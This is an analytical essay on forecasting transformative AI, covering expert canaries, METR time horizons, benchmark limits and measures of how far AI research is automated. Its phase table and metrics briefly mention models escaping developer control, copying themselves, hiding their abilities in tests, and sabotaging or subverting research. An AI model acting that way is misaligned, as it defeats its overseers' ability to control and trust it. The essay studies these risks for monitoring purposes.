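Opinions can be correlated in the same way. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI, and RAND's review treats agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one of them. But it also says that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. Their agreement is still evidence, but weaker than if each had reached its conclusion separately.

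### How researchers have picked their signs

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel offered two tentative answers. One was that AI would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. Results at the time were 50 to 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%. Concrete signs are hard to name on the spot, and two groups of researchers have since tried to do it more carefully.

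*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) sets out a three-step method. The first step is to ask experts about what they know directly. Machine learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone. In the second step, the experts map the milestones, drawing an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would allow progress on B. The third step is to identify the canaries, which are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and the bottlenecks that must be passed to reach later milestones.

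Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on AI that performs like an average adult on the mental skills that economically relevant work requires. They used earlier interviews with 25 experts from several disciplines, and the map picked out three canaries:

- The ability to break an input into separate, abstract parts and recombine them, which they thought grammar and mathematical reasoning depend on.
- Flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned before.
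- The ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew this map themselves instead of convening experts, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it. It has also become clearer since then that the first canary is hard to detect, because nobody can easily see from outside whether a neural network breaks its inputs into parts in the required way. In 2025 an OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the map had placed mathematical reasoning after that canary. Anyone waiting for the canary would probably have noticed the later milestone first. Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledge that the method assumes a delay between a canary and what follows it, and that for some canaries the delay might be almost zero.

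For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Besides asking about internal deployment, they asked what milestones the researchers expected and what evidence would change their minds. Twenty-two of the transcripts contain an answer. Coding ability came up eight times, more than anything else. Demonstrations that AI can do some piece of research alone, even unreliably, came up five times. General growth in productivity, to the point where companies no longer need researchers, came up three times, as did uplift, which is how many times more a person produces with AI than without it. Two participants would watch for companies keeping models internal to get ahead in research.

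Some of the answers are specific enough to check. A professor in China would look for AI that writes 10,000 lines of code without errors, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI. A nonprofit researcher wanted to see AI train a model with 7 billion parameters with almost no human help. A PhD student at Stanford would look for AI that proposes a new approach to post-training and verifies that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. One company researcher assumed that the time horizon would keep doubling every four months and estimated that it would reach 40 hours after perhaps five more doublings, or around spring 2027.

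The eight mentions of coding should count as fewer than eight independent opinions, because several participants cited the same time-horizon measurements by METR, and they tended to report that their colleagues agreed with them. The sample was also partly self-selected, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 agreed. The interviews do show which results these researchers expected, before seeing them, to find hard to explain away.

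They also show a drawback of precise criteria. Participants were divided on "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion it is supposed to prevent. For example, "AI improves itself" describes the danger, but nobody can measure it. Replacing it with "AI scores 90% on this test" makes the red line easy to measure, but the score may have little to do with the danger. Using several concrete indicators, each connected to the danger in a different way, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

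RAND's review found larger gaps in the field as a whole. Nobody can score forecasts of AGI, because it has not arrived. Individuals or small teams built the most influential forecasting models, and no one outside has systematically tried to reproduce them. Benchmarks also quickly stop being useful for comparing leading models. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts. After that, most leading models scored in the high 80s, too close together for the test to be much use in ranking them. When one of a question's answer options was hidden, GPT-4 could guess it 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training.

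The review suggests rethinking the assumption that AGI is far off if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. But it advises against tying an automatic response to any indicator. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. The advice seems right about responses, which depend on circumstances no one can foresee, but it is a weaker objection to fixing in advance what an indicator would show. If people had written down beforehand what passing a professional exam would show, they would at least have had to explain why they changed their minds.

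### What forecasters have got wrong so far

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Anyone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

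Benjamin Todd wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. His main claim was that pre-training, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing power while they answer, and the software that turns them into agents would all keep driving progress through 2028. So far they have. But progress has been faster than Todd assumed when he projected the trend to the end of 2026.

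The forecasters who expected the most progress, by contrast, overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the scenario's speed, that step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect it to take longer because, before counting any speed-up from AI itself, growth in computing power and research staff should slow.

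In these records, progress was faster than most people expected but slower than one of the fastest published scenarios described. Someone whose views resemble the typical expert's should probably expect faster progress than they do now. But a year and a half is a short record, and many of the forecasts were about the same few models and benchmarks, so their errors are correlated. A high score can also mean that a test was easier than it looked, as with chess.

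### Readings that would favor each phase

The table gives one reading per kind of evidence for each phase. A reading is evidence for a phase if it is more likely in that phase than in earlier ones.

| Kind of evidence | Pre-transformative period | Transition period | Imminent period | Takeover-capable models in existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Models need help with software projects that take a person weeks | Models complete multiweek software projects on their own | A model invents a new approach to training and shows that it works on large models | Models match top human experts at nearly all mental work |
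| Automation of AI research | People do most of the hands-on work | AI does more than half of the hands-on work | AI could replace a leading developer's whole research staff | AI builds and trains its successors without people |
| Speed of progress | AI makes researchers somewhat more productive | AI makes researchers about five times as productive | Improvements take a fifth as long as in 2024, over several generations of models | Years of progress take months |
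| Ability to take over | Models know a lot but cannot carry out complex operations alone | Models carry out complex cyber operations alone | In realistic tests, models escape their developer's control and copy themselves | In realistic tests, copies of a model working together defeat every major defense |
| Developers' conduct | Developers release their best models soon after training them | Developers use their best models for research for months before release | A developer keeps its best model in-house and guards it against the most capable states | No distinctive sign |
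| The economy | AI has no clear effect on national statistics | National productivity growth clearly speeds up | World output doubles within four years | World output doubles within one year |

Most of these readings come from milestones that researchers or companies have already published. The multiweek projects and the 50% mark are the triggers in RAND's review, though the 50% is applied here to hands-on work. The new approach to training is the Stanford student's answer to Field and colleagues. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both have thresholds for replacing research staff. The fivefold gain in productivity is Greenblatt's threshold for top security, and the one-fifth figure is OpenAI's. Expert-level performance at nearly all mental work is a step in the AI Futures Project's sequence of milestones. The doublings of output come from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who defined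 a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles in four years before it ever doubles in one. Few published milestones cover the ability to take over, so the last three readings in that row follow from the definitions of the phases and deserve less trust.

The rows are not equally informative. If AI research accelerates inside companies before the economy reacts, all the other indicators could reach the last column while the economic one is still in the first. Normal-looking economic statistics are therefore nearly as likely in the imminent period as in the pre-transformative one, so they are only weak evidence that transformative AI is not imminent. But a four-year doubling of world output would be very strong evidence, because it requires growth of about 19% a year.

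The first three rows also overlap. A model that is very good at software will do well on capability tests, do much of the hands-on research and probably speed it up. Agreement between these rows is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two coding benchmarks, but much weaker than agreement between three independent signs. Tests of a model's ability to take over can mislead because the model might hide its abilities, and developers' conduct can mislead because a company might keep a model in-house simply because it is too expensive to sell.

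### False alarms and missed ones

How much evidence is enough depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the dangerous phase is close, M the cost of having taken no precaution if it is, and F the cost of a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. If the precaution works, it is worth taking when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

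If a missed alarm does nine times as much harm as a false one, the precaution is worth taking above a probability of 10%, but the threshold rises to 50% if the two are equally harmful. These numbers are illustrative too, but they show how two people can agree on the evidence and still disagree on whether to act.

For takeover-capable AI, M is enormous, since nobody could undo the loss of control. That lowers the threshold, and would lower it too far if M were the only consideration. RAND's review points out that people can use this asymmetry to justify almost any amount of precaution. False alarms also do harm, which is easy to overlook. Rules that come too early can favor large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open development and hold back defensive uses of AI. They can also keep research from starting, a loss nobody can measure.

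The formula gives a separate threshold for each precaution. Monitoring costs little and is useful even if transformative AI is decades away, so a probability of a few percent is enough to justify it. Cremer and Whittlestone would also rather monitor some canaries that turn out to be uninformative than miss an important one. Isolating a company's research from the internet costs much more, and stopping a training run while rivals continue may cost even more, so both need stronger evidence.

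False alarms also make later alarms less effective. Grace collected posts from people ignoring fire alarms, and one of them expected to sit through a real fire one day because the alarm in their building went off so often. If a developer or government publicly announces the imminent period and is wrong, fewer people may listen the next time. It can start designing secure data centers and hiring evaluators on weak evidence without announcing anything, and wait to make an announcement until several independent rows of the table point to the imminent period.

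## Read the capability tests

Capability tests are among the earliest public signs of a new phase, because outsiders can run many of them as soon as a model comes out. Most produce a percentage, and it is hard to know what 85% on a coding test means for a company's research. METR's time horizon is measured in human working time instead, which is one reason forecasters rely on it so heavily.

### How METR measures a time horizon

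METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can grade. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to complete the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

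METR then connects a model to the tools it needs and has it attempt every task six times. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated and check that the limit on how much text it could use was high enough.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, which equals h / 4^(1/b). If h were eight hours and b were 1, the 80% horizon would be two hours.

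The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a contractor, and an employee who knows the code would often be quicker. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

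### The trend so far

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test set from 170 tasks to 228 and found faster recent growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements again, using much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

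| Model | Released | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made growth look too fast while models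 were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, but it can't explain the growth since o3, which was already past that range. The horizon rose from 2 hours for o3 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in 17 months, doubling about once every four months.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, because developers can't multiply a large budget item as quickly as a small one. November's doubling time of 3.6 months is a little longer than January's three, but METR changed the tasks in between, so the comparison is weak evidence of a slowdown.

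### Why the test ran out of long tasks

METR can find a model's 50% point only if the model fails a good share of the longer tasks. The tasks in the first study ran from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In the enlarged set, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Long tasks are expensive to add because timing three experts on a month-long task means paying for three months of work.

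METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged task set nearly saturated, meaning that models could already complete most of its tasks. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Above that length, the curve depends on a handful of tasks, and the estimated horizon is mostly a guess about how the model would do on work it hasn't been given.

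The estimates were uncertain even before that. In January 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. As hard enough tasks ran out, the estimates depended more on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less.

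The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This error would shift all the models' horizons together, so it wouldn't change the growth rate. The growth rate could be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

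### From a week to a month

A month-long task is usually counted as four 40-hour weeks, or 160 hours, as Understanding AI, a newsletter, does. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon in September 2026 was 40 hours. The number of doublings still needed is then:

log2(160 / 40) = 2

AI would be able to do month-long tasks in six months if the length of tasks it can do doubles every three months, and in 14 months if it doubles every seven. The table also shows how these times change if the 40-hour figure is off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3.

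| Doubling time | True horizon was 92 hours | True horizon was 40 hours | True horizon was 17 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | November 2026 | March 2027 | July 2027 |
| 4 months | December 2026 | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| 7 months | March 2027 | November 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by eight months if the starting point is fixed, while uncertainty about the starting point moves it by ten months if the doubling time is fixed at four months. So the doubling time, which gets most of the attention, accounts for only about half of the uncertainty in the date. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also makes the dates later. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in the example above, reaching the same task length takes two more doublings, which add six to 14 months.

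The forecast of when AI will complete projects that take several months depends less on the doubling time than one might expect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) extended a three-month doubling time and concluded that AI would complete such projects by mid-2028. If AI can complete tasks of one work week in September 2026, even the old seven-month doubling time gives tasks of about two months by mid-2028.

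Extrapolations of the slower trend have so far been too low. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) projected that AI would be able to do week-long tasks by early 2027, but this happened some months sooner. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the older trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra had about twice that by September.

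METR counts a task as month-long only if it is a single piece of work. An example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. METR wouldn't call that a four-year task if many people could have divided the fixes among themselves.

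### Tests of research itself

Skill at long software tasks may not carry over to research, so several groups have tested research more directly.

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs wouldn't become 52 times faster. But every model gets the same exercise, so the higher scores do reflect progress between models. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, largely because it did well on a similar exercise.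 METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Speeding up code needs no judgement about what is worth doing. To test that judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Claude Opus 4.5's idea better than the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time.

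Those moments favor the model, because Anthropic chose them for the human mistake. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Someone who wants to know how often the model would win overall needs the share of moments, s, at which researchers go wrong:

0.64 × s + 0.20 × (1 − s) > 0.5 only if s > 0.68

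For Mythos Preview to beat the researchers more often than not, the researchers would have to take a poor step in over two-thirds of cases, which is hard to believe of professionals. The model could still be valuable as a second opinion, especially when a researcher is stuck.

Anthropic's third test gave its agents a whole project, which was to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance (0%) and that of a strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, roughly ten times the two people's working hours, and used about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules,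 and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

AI has done worse on METR's tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that for its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

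Anthropic's agents had a score to improve, but no program can check whether a new test of AI is useful. That difference may explain much of the result. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

Anthropic describes a similar division in its own work. Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much weaker at choosing goals.

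AI does show some research judgement, but it is patchy. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. They also cite an automated system that came up with an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. The same review mentions that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

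The gaps may also matter less than they seem. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. In its view, most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If that is right, AI could speed up research a lot even if it never develops good taste.

### Why a score can be too low or too high

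Once a test is saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum, it can't measure much further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzles. Even a successor ten times as capable could gain at most two points on the first and 0.1 points on the second. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers, went from about 20% in 2024 to saturation 15 months later.

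Scores are also too low when testers don't bring out what a model can do, a problem known as poor elicitation. When METR moved to new testing software, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from about 9 minutes to 6, though only the instructions and tools around the model had changed. A developer that has spent months learning to use its own model may get far more from it than an outsider who has had it for a week.

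Other problems make scores too high. METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic grader, but most jobs have neither. Another test, SWE-bench, gives a model a real bug report and automatically checks whether its fix passes the project's tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), project maintainers rejected half of the fixes that had passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. A model that scores 90% might therefore produce acceptable code less than half the time.

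The newest models have the same problem outside coding. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its combined index of benchmarks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. For the same models, the 80% horizon estimated from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the estimate from OpenAI's internal use and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. For the best models of September 2026, Naam's benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the OpenAI estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

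The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert a general index into METR's units, and because some of the tasks that staff give to AI may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the internal figure. Anthropic's models may also do better than either company's, but Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, AI could start completing month-long tasks on METR's test in 2027 and still be unable to do a month of ordinary research work. But four months is a short period, and staff may have been giving AI messier work as it improved, which would hide some of the progress.

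### Results that would separate the transition from the imminent period

Longer time horizons on checkable tasks help to show whether the transition period has begun. Systems completing multiweek software projects without help would favor the view that it has, and a horizon of one work week is only one doubling away from two weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is also consistent with that view. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Results like Hong's are a reason to treat these signs as weaker evidence than they appear to be.

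Horizons are much less useful for distinguishing the transition period from the imminent one, since they should keep growing in both. Even a horizon of several months would be unsurprising in a world where people still had all the important research ideas. Tests of invention and judgement separate the two better. Three results would count for a lot:

- Models invent training methods about as good as recent human ones that they have not seen.
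- Researchers accept an AI's answers to their own unpublished questions about as often as they accept a colleague's.
- Models choose better next steps than researchers at moments picked at random, with people as the judges.

Suppose researchers ask a leading model to invent such a training method. For illustration, say the model would pass this test with 70% probability in the imminent period and 10% in the transition period. A pass would then multiply the odds of the imminent period by 7, and a failure would multiply them by 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. Someone who had put the probability of the imminent period at 20% would raise it to about 64% after a pass and lower it to about 8% after a failure.

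METR's finding that no AI-designed test was useful is weaker evidence against imminent transformative AI than a general failure at AI research would be. Designing tests is only one part of that research, and METR's update covers public models, while companies may have stronger ones in-house. A model that was good enough at hacking and strategy might also be able to take over without being able to do original research.

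Tests of invention also become obsolete sooner than other tests. Once a human discovery is public, the next generation of models will probably learn it in training, and can then repeat it without inventing anything. To keep using this sign, testers need a steady supply of good results that researchers are willing to keep secret for a while.

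## Measure how much AI research is already automated

A model can do well on tests of research and still do little research, because a developer's staff may not trust it with real projects or may spend as long checking its work as they would doing it themselves. The transition period begins when AI does most of the hands-on work at a leading developer. The evidence for that is in the companies' own records, and some companies began publishing parts of these in 2026.

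### The steps of AI research

Most published figures are about code, which is only one part of AI research. Epoch AI has divided frontier AI development into six phases, modeled on the O*NET system for classifying jobs. OpenAI has since sorted its researchers' use of AI agents by the same phases.

| Phase | What it covers | Hours out of 100 (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put people and computing power | 5 |
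| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | 15 |
| Build | Code and datasets | 40 |
| Run | Training runs, test runs, hardware, serving models to users | 15 |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployments, other groups' work | 15 |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | 10 |

The last column is a guess at how 100 hours of human work might divide if nobody used AI. The real split differs between companies, but some split is needed to work out what a figure about code implies for research as a whole. Building, running and analyzing are the hands-on work in the definition of the transition period, and they take 70 of the 100 hours.

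### What companies could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, which they group by how a company would collect them.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams; how often safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behavior; the yearly fall in computing power needed for a given performance |
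| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-made work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how computing power is divided between uses; computing's share of research spending; lists of what AI is permitted to do |

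Only the test scores give much advance notice of automation. Many of the other measures are lagging indicators, which record automation after it has happened. Six of them are especially useful for judging whether people or AI systems are doing the research.

**Researchers' time.** Software could sort what is on a researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. If people moved from doing the work to directing and checking agents, that would be strong evidence of automation. Time records can still understate AI's share, because someone who spends two hours directing agents through 20 hours' worth of work has only the two hours on record. The software would also miss thinking done away from the computer, and staff may not want to be monitored.

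**Computing power for internal use.** If the computing power a company uses to run its models for its own staff grows much faster than the amount it uses for customers, staff are probably handing more work to the models. If both double, the company may just have grown. The comparison can mislead when a more efficient model does the same work with fewer chips, or when strong customer demand takes chips away from staff.

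**Computing's share of research spending.** Chan and colleagues call this the capital share:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending

As AI replaces human labor, computing's share of research spending should rise. But suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research staff and $8 billion on computing, so that computing's share is 80%. If it then spends another $6 billion on larger training runs, the share rises to about 88%, even though AI has taken over none of the researchers' work. The share is easy to calculate from ordinary accounts, but it should be reported alongside the breakdown of computing power.

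**Headcount.** A company that can do the same research with fewer people has probably automated some of it, or else run short of money. Continued hiring is only weak evidence that a company hasn't automated much. As long as some of the work still needs people, AI makes each of them more productive and therefore more valuable, so headcount could keep rising until shortly before full automation.

**Permission lists** record which actions an AI may take, such as changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model, and what human approval each action requires. A company that lets AI launch large training runs without approval has automated a decision that counting AI-written code would not reveal. Practice can differ from the written rules, though, if the person who must approve each request starts approving requests without reading them.

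To measure **defects that escape review**, the company would take a random sample of AI-made code and analyses and record how carefully people had checked each one and when any faults were found. This is fairly simple for code but harder for scientific results, because experts may disagree about what counts as a fault and may find it only years later. The number of faults matters as well as the rate. If 1% of changes cause trouble, the company has 10 incidents to deal with at 1,000 changes a month and 80 at 8,000.

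At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they can merge. In a retrospective analysis it published, the company estimated that this check would have stopped roughly one in three of the bugs that had led to earlier incidents on claude.ai. So AI can find some of the mistakes that skilled engineers missed.

### How much of the code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits.

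Other figures for the same company are quite different. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, as saying in late January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* repeats TIME's figure of 70% to 90% for code used in developing future models. The highest number is the earliest, so growth can't explain the spread. Much of the difference probably comes from what people count: all the code anyone writes, the code for new models, or only the code that passes review and becomes part of the product. Comparing companies is even harder. Alphabet said early in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code, but that doesn't necessarily mean Google was behind.

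Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An argument by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, helps to show why, although others at METR disagree with his modeling. Suppose that every piece of useful code also needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and meetings, and that AI speeds up only the coding. If coding took a share c of an engineer's time before AI, then even instant coding can raise the output of code by at most:

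1 / (1 − c)

If coding took half of engineers' time, automating it could speed up their work by at most a factor of two. For a factor of eight, coding would have to have taken seven-eighths of their time, or 35 hours of a 40-hour week, which is hard to believe of most engineers. Either AI has sped up their other work as well, or they now produce a lot of code they wouldn't have thought worth writing before.

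Probably both have happened. Anthropic says its staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-delayed cleanup. Some of this work is valuable, but it makes the share of code written by AI a poor guide to the share of work that AI has taken over from people. Redwood Research made a similar point in a blog post, guessing that engineers' productivity would less than double at the 90% mark because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

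Counting lines of code can also understate what AI does, because work such as debugging may add almost no lines. At Anthropic, for example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little background. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when people would normally have needed two or three days.

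A company reporting that AI writes 80% of its code could be on either side of the boundary to the transition period, depending on how much of the building effort that code represents. In the illustrative 100 hours, if the code represents 80% of the building effort, or 32 hours, AI reaches half of the 70 hands-on hours once it also does a tenth of the running and analyzing. If people still write the difficult parts, and the code represents only half of the building effort, AI would have to do half of the running and analyzing to reach the same point.

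### How much agents do, and how much help they need

The best published evidence for the other phases comes from OpenAI. Until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, which eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day. This total includes agents started by other agents.

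This figure measures running time, so it can overstate or understate how much research agents do. Agents may wait for a program to finish, repeat each other's work or spend hours on a dead end. An agent may also finish in 20 minutes what would take a person all day. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the average covers very different jobs.

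Researchers use AI unevenly. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively. So a minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of the 3.1 workdays, and a typical researcher's job may have changed less than the average suggests.

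The kinds of work the agents do have also changed. In January, they mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, they produced more output in every category of research work, and their output grew notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal part of their output.

A more indirect sign is that OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support. The company knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone instead. Attendance has also fallen at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Nobody has much reason to exaggerate these declines. They suggest that agents have replaced some human work, whereas a rise in agents' running time might only mean that agents are doing more of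 everything.

The agents still need a lot of help with longer tasks. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a short hint or a rescue, so the figure doesn't show how much of the work people did. It also leaves out tasks whose outcome OpenAI's automatic classifier couldn't determine, which are probably the vaguer ones, where agents tend to do worse. But the agents improved during those months, so the latest ones may need less help than the average suggests.

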